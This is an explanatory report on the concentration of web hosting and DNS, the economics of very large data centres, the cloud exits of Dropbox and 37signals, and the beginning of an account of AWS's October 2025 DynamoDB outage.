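Suppose the teapot shop's server and database run on AWS in Virginia, and Cloudflare's content delivery network answers its visitors. A researcher who looks up the shop's address gets a Cloudflare address and counts the shop as a Cloudflare site. The result would be the same if the server were in the owner's office. Habib and colleagues state that they call whoever serves the page to the visitor its "hosting provider", because that last step affects whether people can reach the site.

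Their figures therefore overstate how many sites run on Cloudflare's machines and understate how many run on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's. The figures are better evidence of what would happen if Cloudflare failed. The teapot shop's customers could not reach it, although its server in Virginia was working. If AWS failed instead, Cloudflare might still show visitors its saved copies of the teapot pictures, but nobody could place an order.

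#### Why an earlier study found little consolidation

Measured concentration depends as much on which websites are counted as on which providers are. In *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation*, Zembruzki, Sommese and colleagues (2021) looked at every registered name they could get under 19 endings such as .com and .nl, about 150 million names. Five American companies hosted more than a third of them, a share that had grown slightly since 2017. Local companies hosted most names under their own country's ending, but Canada was an exception, with most of its names at American companies.

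Their review of earlier work mentions a 2016 study that identified 45,434 hosting providers and found surprisingly little consolidation. Counting firms makes the market look crowded because hosting is cheap to start and tens of thousands of small firms survive, even though a few companies host most websites. The 150-country study found more than 11,000 very small regional providers, but it also found that fewer than 206 providers hosted 90% of popular sites in every country.

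Counting every registered name, rather than only popular sites, creates a different problem because many names have no real website. In 2021, Google ranked as the largest host by this count, with 36 million names, but 17 million of them pointed to a single address that showed a template page for unused names.

### Sites that one failure can take down

In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that ran DNS for other firms, caused outages at more than 60 large sites and services, including CNN, GitHub, the New York Times and Netflix. The sites' own servers were working, and Netflix had already rebuilt its systems to survive failures.

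Researchers say a site has a critical dependence on an outside provider if it becomes unreachable when that provider fails. They have mostly studied DNS companies, content delivery networks, and certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that browsers use to check that a site is genuine.

Estimates of how many sites critically depend on outside providers vary widely. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (Kumar, Asif and colleagues, 2021) cites an American study from 2020 in which 84.8% of the 100,000 most popular sites critically depended on an outside DNS provider. The 2021 study looked up the 500 most popular sites in each of 50 countries from inside that country. Critical dependence ranged from 9% for delivery networks to 61% for DNS, both in China. These figures are probably lower because the lists were shorter. A country's 500 biggest sites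 can afford to run their own DNS or pay two companies for it, and the 2020 study found that less popular sites depend more on outside providers.

Wang, MacMillan and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look at the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers*, examined the name servers (the machines that hold a site's DNS entries) of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2021. They found that 75.8% of the sites kept all their name servers with one organisation. Netflix, for example, had four, all at AWS. Twitter had four at Amazon and six at Dyn, so it could lose either company and stay reachable. According to practicespace (2025), in *A Handful of Companies Control the Majority of the Internet's Core Infrastructure*, the same team presented a wider version of the work in November 2025 and still found that over 70% of top sites relied on a single organisation for DNS.

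Wang and colleagues also separated sites that a provider's failure would make unreachable from those it would only affect. If Cloudflare had failed in 2021, 18.9% of the 10,000 sites would have lost their front page, but 45.7% relied on Cloudflare for something, such as a font, a picture or code that their pages load. For Amazon the figures were 17.4% and 43.6%. Both companies' front-page shares have changed little since. Using a slightly different method, Gundelach and colleagues placed 21% of the 10,000 most popular sites at Cloudflare and 17% at Amazon in 2026. Cloudflare's recent growth must therefore have come mostly from smaller sites.

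A site that uses Cloudflare to deliver its pages generally has to use Cloudflare's DNS too, so it depends on the company for both. This is partly why concentration in DNS looks so much like concentration in hosting.

Certificates are more concentrated than hosting or DNS. The 150-country study found only 45 certificate authorities in use, and seven of them covered 98% of sites. Slovakia had the highest concentration score for certificates, 0.33, compared with 0.05 for hosting, because more than half its popular sites used the same authority, Let's Encrypt. But a short outage at an authority does less harm than one at a DNS company. Certificates last for weeks or months, and a site can send browsers proof that its certificate is still valid, so they do not have to ask the authority. Having few authorities may even be safer, since browsers accept a certificate for any site from any authority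 they trust, so each additional one gives attackers another target.

All these studies look at websites from outside, so they can make a site seem more or less safe than it is. A site with a spare host that takes over only in an emergency is safer than it appears. Another site may seem to use only a delivery network while its database sits in a single AWS region. After the 2025 talk, the network researcher Brian Trammell pointed out that the survey could not show which availability zones a site used, or what would happen to it if us-east-1 failed.

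The table gives three of the measures for five companies. The DNS column shows the share of the 10,000 most popular sites that kept all their name servers with each company.

| Company | Cloud spending, Q3 2026 | Addresses of top million sites, February 2026 | Sole DNS provider, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Google | 16% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
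| Akamai | about 1% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Cloudflare | not listed | 40.0% | 22.6% |

Of the three largest cloud providers, Microsoft has the widest gap between its share of spending and its share of websites. Businesses that moved to Azure often brought internal programs that the public never uses, so a survey of websites misses most of what would stop if Azure failed. Cloudflare's revenue is an equally poor measure of how many sites would become unreachable if Cloudflare failed.

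## What a very large data centre saves

A server costs less to run in a building with 50,000 others than in one with 1,000. This helps explain why so much computing moved to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but a provider gets much of the saving long before it reaches their size.

### One server for one hour

James Hamilton, an engineer who worked on data centres at Microsoft and later at Amazon, posted a spreadsheet on his blog, Perspectives, that estimates the cost of a large data centre. The 2010 version describes a building with 46,000 servers. In *Internet-Scale Datacenter Economics*, Hamilton (2011) assumed that each server costs $1,450, electricity costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, and a building that can feed 8 megawatts to its computers costs $88 million. He spread the price of the servers over three years and that of the building over ten, with interest at 5%, and added the running costs.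 The total is about $3.5 million a month, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Hamilton*, a news report on the model. That comes to $76 a month for each server, or 10.4 cents an hour.

The server accounts for 5.9 of the 10.4 cents. The equipment that distributes power and removes heat adds 1.9 cents, electricity 1.4, network equipment 0.8 and the rest of the building 0.4. The building initially costs $88 million and the servers $67 million, but the owner replaces the servers three to five times during the building's life.

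Hamilton published the model partly to correct the common belief that electricity is the largest cost. The electricity bill is only 13% of the total. Adding the transformers, batteries and cooling equipment, which exist only to deliver electricity and remove the heat it produces, brings the share to 31%. Hamilton assumed that for every watt that reached a computer, the building used another 0.45 watts. Google was already reporting less than 0.2.

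The model leaves out staff costs because they vary so much between companies. Hamilton wrote that they fall to about 3% of the total, or 0.3 cents an hour, in the best-run large services.

Two years earlier, *Where Does the Power Go and What to do About it?* (Hamilton, 2008) had put the monthly cost of about 50,000 servers at $5.6 million, or 15.4 cents per server-hour. The cost then fell by a third, although the data centre was no bigger, because servers had become cheaper and used less power. A company with ten servers could buy those cheaper machines too, so a large provider's falling costs do not all come from its size.

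### Two early estimates of the advantage

*Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), a paper by computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, made Hamilton's work widely known. It reproduced his comparison, in 2006 prices, of a medium-sized data centre with about 1,000 servers and a very large one with about 50,000. Internet capacity cost $95 a month per megabit per second in the medium-sized data centre and $13 in the very large one. Storing a gigabyte for a month cost $2.20 in the medium-sized one and 40 cents in the very large one. One administrator looked after about 140 servers in the medium-sized one and more than 1,000 in the very large one. The two data centres differed by a factor of about five to seven on each measure, and Hamilton (2008) gave a range of five to ten for large services as a whole.

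Armbrust and colleagues concluded that very large data centres could buy hardware, bandwidth and power at a fifth to a seventh of the usual price. But Hamilton's comparison contains no price for servers, which make up more than half the cost. *The Economics of the Cloud*, a Microsoft paper by Harms and Yamartino (2010), put the discount for large hardware buyers at up to 30%. Cloudscaling's *Understanding Cloud Datacenter Economies of Scale* argued that even this advantage was small for ordinary servers, because their makers earned margins of only about 25% and gave steep discounts on orders of $1 million. Cloudscaling was a consultancy that helped smaller companies build clouds, so it had an interest in saying they could compete. On this point it was probably right, since a manufacturer with a 25% margin can't sell at a fifth of its normal price.

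Cloudscaling also thought the bandwidth figures were out of date. By 2010 a buyer who committed to a gigabit per second, for about $5,000 a month, could get good capacity for under $5 per megabit. The largest buyers paid perhaps half or a third of that.

Harms and Yamartino made the larger claim that total costs are 80% lower in a data centre with 100,000 servers than in one with 1,000. Their example is a program that uses only 10% of an ordinary server, so the 80% includes the savings from filling the server with other customers' work. It also includes the savings from having many customers share one copy of an application, maintained by one team. Without those two effects, a server in the larger data centre costs a little less than half as much as one in the smaller, according to eWeek's *How Microsoft Assesses Future of Cloud Economics*. The two effects must therefore cut costs further,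 by a factor of up to two and a half.

Adding up the separate advantages gives a rough check on the "less than half" claim. The right-hand column below starts from Hamilton's 2010 costs, removes a 30% discount on servers, and prices electricity at 10.15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the average American commercial rate that year. Both columns take staff costs from Cloudscaling, which estimated $75 a month per server at an ordinary company and $7.50 at Microsoft.

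| Cents per server-hour | Very large data centre | About 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Power distribution and cooling | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Electricity | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Network equipment | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rest of the building | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Staff | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| Total | 11.4 | 23.9 |

The larger data centre costs slightly less than half as much, and staff account for three-quarters of the difference. At the smaller company, the people looking after a server cost more than the server. The staff saving comes from automation, which a company with 1,000 servers can also adopt, though it has fewer machines to spread the cost over. Increasing the number of servers per administrator also eventually brings little further saving. Cloudscaling believed that Google had ten times as many servers per administrator as Microsoft, but this would save Google less than one more cent an hour.

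### Evidence since 2010

Years later, Hamilton told a reader of his blog that tiny data centres are very expensive per rack and that costs fall as racks are added, but by less and less. Enlarging an already very large building saves very little, while the number of machines that one rare accident can stop still grows in proportion to the building's size. When another reader mentioned a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Norway, Hamilton's first remark was about how much could fail at once.

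One gigawatt is now a normal size for an AI data centre. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has modelled a typical American one and estimates that it costs $8.5 billion a year. Under Epoch's assumptions about prices and use, electricity costs about $590 million of that, or 7%, compared with 13% in Hamilton's model. The total depends far more on how long the computers last. It is $7 billion a year if they last seven years and $13 billion if they last three.

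Epoch's earlier model, for a data centre a tenth of the size, had a cost of $10.8 million per megawatt, compared with $8.5 million in the later model. This is weak evidence for savings from size, because Epoch also switched to a newer type of server and updated some of its prices. The British competition authority's 2025 finding that larger providers have lower average costs is better evidence, because it covers real companies.

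### Pooling customers

Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates that organisations use between 5% and 20% of their own servers' capacity. A provider that uses the spare capacity for other customers' work needs fewer servers in total.

A customer might need 100 units of computing on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much demand varies around the average) of 50. To be safe, the customer would buy the average plus three standard deviations, or 250 units, and would use 40% of them on average.

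A provider serving 100 such customers faces an average total demand of 10,000 units. If the customers' peaks are unrelated, one customer's peak often coincides with another's quiet spell, so the standard deviation of the total is only 500, ten times that of one customer rather than a hundred times. The provider needs 10,000 + 3 × 500 = 11,500 units and uses 87% of them on average.

Customers' busy moments are usually related, however. Shops are all busy before Christmas, and offices all open in the morning. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two customers, which is fairly weak, the standard deviation of the total rises from 500 to 2,280. The provider needs 16,841 units and uses 59%. In general, for n customers with correlation r, the share of capacity in use is

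1 ÷ (1 + 1.5 × √(r + (1 − r)/n))

| Customers in the pool | Unrelated demand | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 55.7% |
| 100 | 87.0% | 59.4% |
| 1,000 | 95.5% | 59.8% |
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 59.8% |

As n grows, the term (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r remains, so no number of customers can raise the pool's utilisation above 60%. The first hundred customers cut the capacity needed per customer by a third, and the next 9,900 cut it by less than 1%. Harms and Yamartino found the same diminishing returns in a simulation with only random demand, where 1,000 servers were enough to reach about 90% utilisation. They accepted that even the largest cloud can't smooth out swings that affect the whole market.

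Pooling therefore can't explain by itself why three companies lead. Rackspace had 29,000 business customers in 2007, far more than it needed for pooling. The mix of customers matters more than their number. If a provider lowers the correlation from 0.2 to 0.05 by combining offices with video services that are busy in the evening, its ceiling rises from 60% to 75%. The three largest providers probably have the best mix. But a shop's database in Virginia can't easily move to spare machines in Tokyo for the night, so each region is largely its own pool.

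Pooling also helps the provider more directly than the customer, who pays for a rented machine whether it is busy or not. Animoto, a start-up that makes videos from people's photographs, became famous for adding about 3,500 rented servers in three days. Harms and Yamartino report that Animoto later found over half of what it was paying for was often idle. It had to redesign its software to cut its operating costs by 20%.

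### What goes on getting cheaper

Some costs do keep falling as a provider grows, mainly those that it pays once however many servers it has.

Software is the clearest case. Fifteen engineers built the first version of EC2, according to Cloudscaling, which later guessed that all of AWS employed about 200 engineers at $30 million a year. That comes to 8.6 cents per server-hour across the 40,000 servers that Cloudscaling thought EC2 had, nearly as much as Hamilton's whole data centre costs per server-hour. Across four million servers, it comes to less than a tenth of a cent. The same applies to security staff, Hamilton's example of what a company with millions of servers can afford. The large providers offer far more services than they did in 2010 and need many more engineers, but a smaller rival that wants to offer the same services has to write just as much software.

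Standard machines make the software cheaper to write and run. Google reportedly used as few as five designs for more than a million servers, while Yahoo had over 800 designs and started its cloud project largely to get rid of them.

Buying power also continues to grow with size, mainly for equipment made to order rather than ordinary servers. A large buyer can have servers designed for its own buildings, without parts it does not use, and buy the components directly from their makers. Large cloud companies had begun to buy network switches from the Taiwanese factories that supplied the well-known brands, at about a tenth of Cisco's price per connection. Smaller companies could use the same factories if they had engineers who knew what to order.

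A large provider also runs its own network between data centres. This lets it build where electricity is cheap, because moving data by optical fibre costs less than moving electricity by power line. In 2009 a kilowatt-hour cost 3.6 cents in Idaho, 10 in California and 18 in Hawaii. In Hamilton's model, paying the Idaho price would save about 0.7 cents per server-hour, or $2.7 million a year across 46,000 servers. The fibre costs much the same whether it serves one data centre or ten, so the saving per server grows with the traffic.

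### Chips of their own

Custom chips have become the most valuable of these advantages, because computers are the largest cost and those for AI are very expensive. Designing a chip costs roughly the same whether the company makes a thousand or a million. If a design cost $1 billion, it would add $10,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 100,000, but only $200 in a run of five million. All three hyperscalers can use their chips in their own data centres without first finding buyers for them.

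Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in 2026 that its Maia 200 chip produces over 30% more tokens per dollar than the newest of the other chips in its data centres, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Each token, a fragment of a word that an AI model reads or writes, therefore costs about 23% less. This is Microsoft's own figure and may vary a good deal between models. Microsoft's general-purpose processor, Cobalt, is in nearly half its data-centre regions. Amazon said in July that its chip business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026).

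Google sells its AI chips, called TPUs, to other data-centre operators, which spreads the design cost over still more chips. But its competitors get some of the benefit, and companies that aren't hyperscalers can now use the chips too.

### The capital needed to compete

Armbrust and colleagues described a very large data centre as a $100 million project, and thought that only companies that already had such buildings and the software to run them could become providers. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, or $100 million about every four hours, according to Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026).

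| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 | Cloud operating margin, Q3 2025 | Cloud operating margin, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220bn | about 35% | 38.7% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205bn | 23.7% | 36.2% |
| Microsoft | about $170bn | not given for Azure | not given for Azure |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together expect to spend about $590 billion, more than the $558 billion that customers paid to all the world's cloud providers in the year to September. Not all of the $590 billion is for cloud customers, since Google also builds data centres for search and Amazon builds warehouses. The Alphabet forecast comes from TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), and the Microsoft forecast comes from The Tribune's *Microsoft revenue rises 19% to USD 92.3 billion as cloud growth accelerates* (2026).

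Spending on this scale strains even these companies. Amazon (2026) reported that its spending on buildings and equipment exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion over twelve months. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares in a single quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Microsoft still had cash left over, but it could not spend as fast as it planned. Its forecast for 2026 spending fell from about $190 billion in the spring to $175 billion by July, and fell again in October. The company blamed late deliveries of data-centre capacity for its low spending that quarter, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

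Capital spending mainly keeps out companies that can't raise the money, such as HP and Verizon a decade ago, and does not in itself make a server-hour cheaper. It has not kept out neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. But Synergy's chief analyst expects many of them to find it very hard to make a profit, according to TelecomTV.

### Who keeps the saving

Providers can pass lower costs on as lower prices or keep them as profit. Amazon did some of both in its early years. Armbrust and colleagues calculated that heavy users of AWS saw storage prices fall by 20% and network prices by 50% in two and a half years. EC2's basic machine still cost 10 cents an hour in early 2009, the same as at its launch in 2006, though Amazon had added four other types. Yet computing costs were falling fastest. In 2008 a dollar bought 16 times as much processing power as in 2003,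 10 times as much disk storage and 2.7 times as much network capacity.

Armbrust and colleagues nevertheless thought S3 was much cheaper than owning disks. They compared the $6 it cost to buy disk space for three copies of ten gigabytes with the $1.20 to $1.50 a month it cost to rent it. But the buyer pays the $6 only once, so S3 cost more after about five months, unless the buyer's staff costs made up the difference.

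Amazon's charges for moving data also look high compared with Cloudscaling's figures. At $5 a month per megabit per second, on a line that is half full on average, a gigabyte costs about 3 cents to send. AWS charged 10 to 15 cents. Cloudscaling wrote that most cloud and hosting companies bought bandwidth cheaply and did not usually pass the saving on to smaller customers. Armbrust and colleagues thought AWS's price was better than a medium-sized company could get, but they assumed such a company paid $36 per megabit in 2008. Both may have been right if bandwidth prices fell sharply in the two years between their estimates.

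Competition later pushed prices down, as when Microsoft promised in 2013 to match Amazon's. But the margins of the largest providers suggest that they keep a large part of what they save. AWS had an operating margin of about 17% when Amazon first published its results in 2015. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 38.7%, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026), and AWS earned 63% of Amazon's operating profit on 23% of its sales. Google Cloud's margin was about 17% in the third quarter of 2024, calculated from figures in Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and 36.2% two years later, according to Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026). Part of that rise comes from selling AI chips.

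Microsoft's figures are harder to compare because they combine Azure with software such as Microsoft 365. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* gives a gross margin of 66% for the September 2026 quarter, before costs such as research and sales staff. Two years earlier it was 71%, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. The latest fall happened mainly because Azure, which is less profitable than the software, has become a larger part of the total.

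These margins may overstate how profitable the business will be in the long run. A company spreads the cost of a server over its expected life, so much of what the hyperscalers are spending in 2026 will reduce their profits only in later years. If AI chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than expected, the reduction will be larger.

A rough calculation can estimate how AWS and its customers split the savings. When a customer pays AWS $1, about 61 cents covers AWS's costs and 39 cents is operating profit. A company with 1,000 servers has costs about 2.1 times as high, according to the earlier table, so it would spend $1.29 to do the same computing itself. AWS's size and automation therefore save 68 cents, of which the customer gets 29 and AWS 39. The calculation combines costs from 2010 with a margin from 2026, and it assumes that the company's own servers would be as busy as the rented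 ones.

The result depends mostly on staff. If the company could run its 1,000 servers with as few people per server as Microsoft did, its costs would be only about 1.3 times those of AWS, and the same computing would cost it 79 cents. It would then save money by leaving if its work was steady enough to keep the machines busy and moving did not cost too much. The file-storage company Dropbox and the software company 37signals found that owning their servers was cheaper.

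## Dropbox and 37signals, two firms that left the cloud

Dropbox keeps copies of people's files so that they can open them on any of their devices. In its early years it ran entirely on AWS. Drew Houston, one of its founders, had heard stories of people hauling servers around in the boots of their cars. In *Dropbox*, a history on the website of Sequoia, one of the company's investors, Houston recalled that renting servers spared the company this work for "a slightly bigger check" each month. The bill grew with the company, and by the end of 2016 Dropbox had moved the vast majority of its users' files to its own machines.

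### What Dropbox saved

Dropbox built its own storage equipment and put it in data-centre space that it leased and operated, according to the *S-1* (2018) it filed before listing its shares. During the move, it paid extra to keep users' files both in the cloud and on its own equipment. It stopped doing this in the last quarter of 2016.

In 2016 Dropbox paid its outside data-centre provider $92.5 million less than in 2015, but spent $53.0 million more on its own equipment, buildings and support. Dropbox's filing reported a net saving of $39.5 million. Fortune (2018) put the saving over two years at about $75 million. Fortune also gave a figure of $35.1 million for 2016, but this is probably the 2017 saving, since adding it to the filing's $39.5 million gives $74.6 million.

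Some of the savings had little to do with owning servers. Dropbox had been paying for two copies of many files, so its earlier costs were unusually high. In 2016 it also freed storage by closing the accounts of some free users who had been inactive for a year and did not answer its emails. But the filing compares each year with the one before, and Dropbox's revenue grew by 40% in 2016. If its files grew too, staying on AWS would have cost more than in 2015, and the true saving was larger.

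Dropbox's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the service, rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2016 and 67% in 2017. Most of the increase came from higher revenue. Without the $39.5 million saved by leaving the cloud, the 2016 margin would still have been 49%.

### What 37signals saved

The software firm 37signals is far smaller than Dropbox. It makes Basecamp, which teams use to organise projects, and HEY, an email service. When it decided to leave the cloud, it had about 80 employees, roughly ten of whom ran its computers, according to the company podcast *Leaving the Cloud*. Basecamp already ran mostly on the company's own servers, but HEY and several older products ran on AWS. The company published its cloud bill in *Our cloud spend in 2022*.

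| AWS service | Cost in 2022 |
|---|---|
| File storage (S3) | $907,838 |
| Virtual machines and the software that manages them | $759,983 |
| Search | $519,959 |
| Databases | $473,196 |
| Fast temporary storage | $123,852 |
| Content delivery | $66,742 |
| Everything else | $349,994 |
| Total | $3,201,564 |

37signals had already worked hard to cut its AWS bill, which had once been twice as large. In 2023 it bought twenty Dell servers, half for a data centre in Virginia and half for one in Chicago, and by that summer it had moved seven applications onto them. David Heinemeier Hansson, its co-owner and chief technology officer, reported in *Our cloud-exit savings will now top ten million over five years* (2024) that the servers had cost about $700,000 and that the AWS bill for 2024 had fallen to $1.3 million, all of it for file storage. Storage charges had risen by about $400,000 since 2022,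 so the company had eliminated $2.3 million of other charges.

The files stayed in the cloud because 37signals had signed a four-year storage contract in 2021 to get a lower price. By early 2025 storage cost nearly $1.5 million a year. *It's five grand a day to miss our S3 exit* (Hansson, 2025) describes the replacement, two systems made by Pure Storage that together hold 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes). They cost $1.5 million, plus a little under $1 million for five years of support.

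In 37signals' *Moving Mountains of Data off S3*, programmer Jeremy Daer describes moving the company's files, about five petabytes of data, not counting duplicates, in roughly five billion files. Copying them over a very fast dedicated line took less than ten days, but Daer found that confirming nothing was missing took as much work as copying. Commercial services would have charged tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so Daer wrote a program instead. According to The Stack, AWS waived an exit fee of about $250,000 on condition that 37signals move everything out by a deadline.

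Five years of servers, storage and support cost about $3.2 million, the same as the AWS bill for 2022 alone. Five years of AWS at that rate would have cost $16 million. Basecamp's *We left the cloud* claims a saving of about $10 million, less than the difference, which leaves some room for costs that these figures omit. The new machines fitted into racks the company was already paying for, which had enough spare power. The savings do not account for the staff time spent writing the copying program and Kamal, a tool for installing applications on any server. The operations team stayed the same size.

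37signals publicly argues for leaving the cloud. It runs a campaign page about its exit and gives Kamal away, and in *Why we're leaving the cloud* Hansson called it "a duty" to swim against the stream. The company's detailed bills make the savings believable. But a firm that regretted leaving would have much less reason to publish its accounts, so the public examples probably make leaving look better than it usually is.

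### A calculation for renting or owning

Other firms can use the price of the Dell servers to estimate the yearly cost of owning a server. Each cost about $35,000, or $7,000 a year over five years. If rack space, electricity and repairs cost another $7,000 a year, the total is $14,000 a year.

Each server has 192 virtual processors, the unit in which cloud providers rent out computing. At an assumed 2.5 cents per processor-hour on a long contract, renting the same capacity all year costs 192 × 8,760 × $0.025, or about $42,000. Renting is therefore three times as expensive for a machine that is always needed.

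Suppose two firms each use ten servers on average. One needs ten all year and buys two spares. The other needs six for most of the year and 60 for the remaining 27 days.

| | Steady demand | Spiky demand |
|---|---|---|
| Servers to buy | 12 | 60 |
| Owning everything, per year | $168,000 | $840,000 |
| Renting everything, per year | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Owning six and renting the rest | | $252,000 |

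The average is the same for both firms, so they pay the same rent. An owner has to buy enough for the busiest day. Owning is cheaper if

peak demand ÷ average demand < cost of renting a server for a year ÷ cost of owning it for a year

With these prices the right-hand side is 3. The steady firm's ratio, counting its spares, is 1.2 and the spiky firm's is 6, so the ratio of peak to average demand determines whether owning or renting servers is cheaper. A cloud provider can absorb the spiky firm's peak because it pools demand from many customers.

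The firm with spiky demand does best by owning the six servers it always needs and renting the rest for its peak. This saves $168,000 a year compared with renting everything, whatever the price of short rentals, because the firm rents for its peak either way. Hansson gave similar advice in 37signals' *The Big Cloud Exit FAQ*: "buy the baseline, rent the spike". He wrote that firms that regularly face peaks of five to ten times their normal demand may be good candidates for the cloud.

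A small firm can lose the saving from owning servers if it has to hire staff to run them. If the steady firm has to hire one more engineer at $200,000 a year, its saving falls from $252,000 to $52,000. A firm that needs only two servers would save about $42,000 by owning three, which is about a fifth of an engineer's pay. 37signals and Dropbox already employed the people they needed.

### Buying hardware in 2026

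The prices in this calculation come from 2023, and AI companies have since bought so much memory and flash storage that both have become scarce. A terabyte of server memory cost about $4,100 in the third quarter of 2025 and $14,400 by early 2026, according to StoreHub (2026), a university report on data storage. Flash storage for businesses rose from $80–$150 a terabyte to around $500. Each 37signals server has 384 gigabytes of memory and 19 terabytes of flash, so these increases would add about $11,000, or a third, to its price, but renting would still cost 2.6 times as much as owning.

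Prices of other machines have risen much more. Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that servers with a lot of memory had tripled in cost, and that manufacturers were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts. If the steady firm's servers cost three times as much, owning them would cost $336,000 a year and save $84,000, less than one engineer's pay.

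The storage 37signals bought would be far more expensive at 2026 prices. Hansson said in 2026 that the $1.5 million system now had a list price of $19 million, according to *Those Who Left the Cloud Made a Killing* (Vonng, 2026). Few large customers pay list price, but the drives alone would be expensive. According to a storage vendor's figures in StorageNewsletter, the price of a 30-terabyte flash drive rose from $2,768 to $18,080 in a year, which raised the cost of the 600 drives needed for 18 petabytes from $1.7 million to $10.8 million. Five years of S3 at $1.5 million a year would have cost $7.5 million. After $1 million for support, 37signals could have spent at most $6.5 million on hardware before the move lost money. Hard drives of the same size cost $1,216 each, or $0.7 million for 600. Daer said they would have been fast enough for everyday use, though they take more power and space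 and need replacing more often.

Renters are partly shielded from these increases for a while. Webhosting.Today's *The cheap VPS era is over* (2026) explains that the hyperscalers buy memory under contracts negotiated years ahead. Andy Jassy, now Amazon's chief executive, has argued that companies unable to buy memory at a workable price are moving to the cloud sooner. But rents can rise too. AWS raised the price of its AI chips by 20%, according to The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites*. Vonng, who develops free software for firms that run their own databases, argues that buying hardware protects a firm against such rises, though this protection lasts only until the hardware wears out and the firm has to buy again.

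### Whether other firms could do the same

Both companies were unusually well placed to leave. Dropbox mostly stores files, which take up the same space day and night, and it was large enough to design its own equipment. 37signals had no surge in demand like Black Friday, had kept servers in rented racks since 2010 and had been profitable for over 20 years. An airline or ticket seller with a few programmers would face higher peaks in demand and have less help running its own servers.

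Some engineers also doubted that 37signals had used the cloud properly. Daly argued in *The cloud isn't the issue, you're just using it wrong* that companies should rent services rather than servers. This is a fair objection to moving old programs to virtual machines unchanged, but it only partly applies to 37signals, because the company was already paying AWS nearly $1 million a year for managed search and databases. Hansson complained that these services still needed people to manage them. Redesigning seven applications to use more of Amazon's services would also have been a large project, as Netflix's redesign was.

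The blogger brandur worried about the night work that comes with owning servers. At the image company iStock in 2011, operations staff travelled to the data centres at all hours, and owning servers cost much more than the hardware alone. 37signals pays the data-centre company Deft to install machines and swap failed parts, so its own staff hardly ever visit the data centres.

Industriemagazin's *Steigende Cloud-Kosten*, an Austrian trade article on companies moving work back from the cloud, uses 37signals as its prominent example and lists slow performance and complicated management as reasons besides cost. The insurer GEICO has also been moving back, partly to cut a cloud bill of $300 million a year, according to The Stack. That bill, Dropbox's $92.5 million and the whole 37signals bill total about $396 million a year, less than a thousandth of the world's yearly cloud spending.

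A good survey would be better evidence than three examples, but it would have to measure how much computing each firm moved. A company that moved one database back to its own servers and a company that closed its AWS account would both answer yes if asked only whether they had moved work back.

Spending figures suggest that far more work is moving to the cloud than leaving it. Even without AI services, quarterly cloud spending grew by about 65% in the three years after 37signals moved its applications out. However, many medium-sized firms could have left without noticeably slowing this growth.

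### What a departing firm still rents

Neither company built a data centre. Dropbox leased space in other companies' buildings, paid for internet bandwidth, and kept paying outside providers for some hosting. Dropbox reported that its bill for hosting used in software development rose by $4.5 million in 2017, the year after the move.

37signals says it rents four cabinets, with power, at each of its two sites, and that Deft runs both buildings. It also pays for a content delivery network to reach customers abroad. After leaving AWS, it therefore still depends on a few outside companies, although it chose most of them separately and can replace them one at a time.

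Storage is the weakest point. The two sites hold copies of the same files on equipment from the same manufacturer, running the same operating system, so one bug could damage both copies. 37signals updates the two sites at different times to reduce the risk. Daer said the company was also considering a third site, which would use another vendor's software and either hard drives or a different kind of flash.

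## The AWS outage of October 2025

The data centers in a cloud region run the same software, so one bug can affect them all. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a bug in AWS's automation for its Northern Virginia region deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that thousands of companies and much of AWS itself depend on. Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the resulting failures lasted until 2:20 PM the next day.

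### How DynamoDB lost its addresses

DynamoDB is a platform service. A customer's program looks up the service's regional name in DNS, then sends requests to it over the network. That name points to hundreds of load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests among many servers. The list of their addresses changes constantly as AWS adds capacity and machines break, so software keeps the DNS entries up to date.

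AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two parts of this software. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing which to use and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor applies the plan by changing the entries in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors, each in a different availability zone, so that losing a zone can't stop the updates. All three do the same work, and two can safely apply the same plan.

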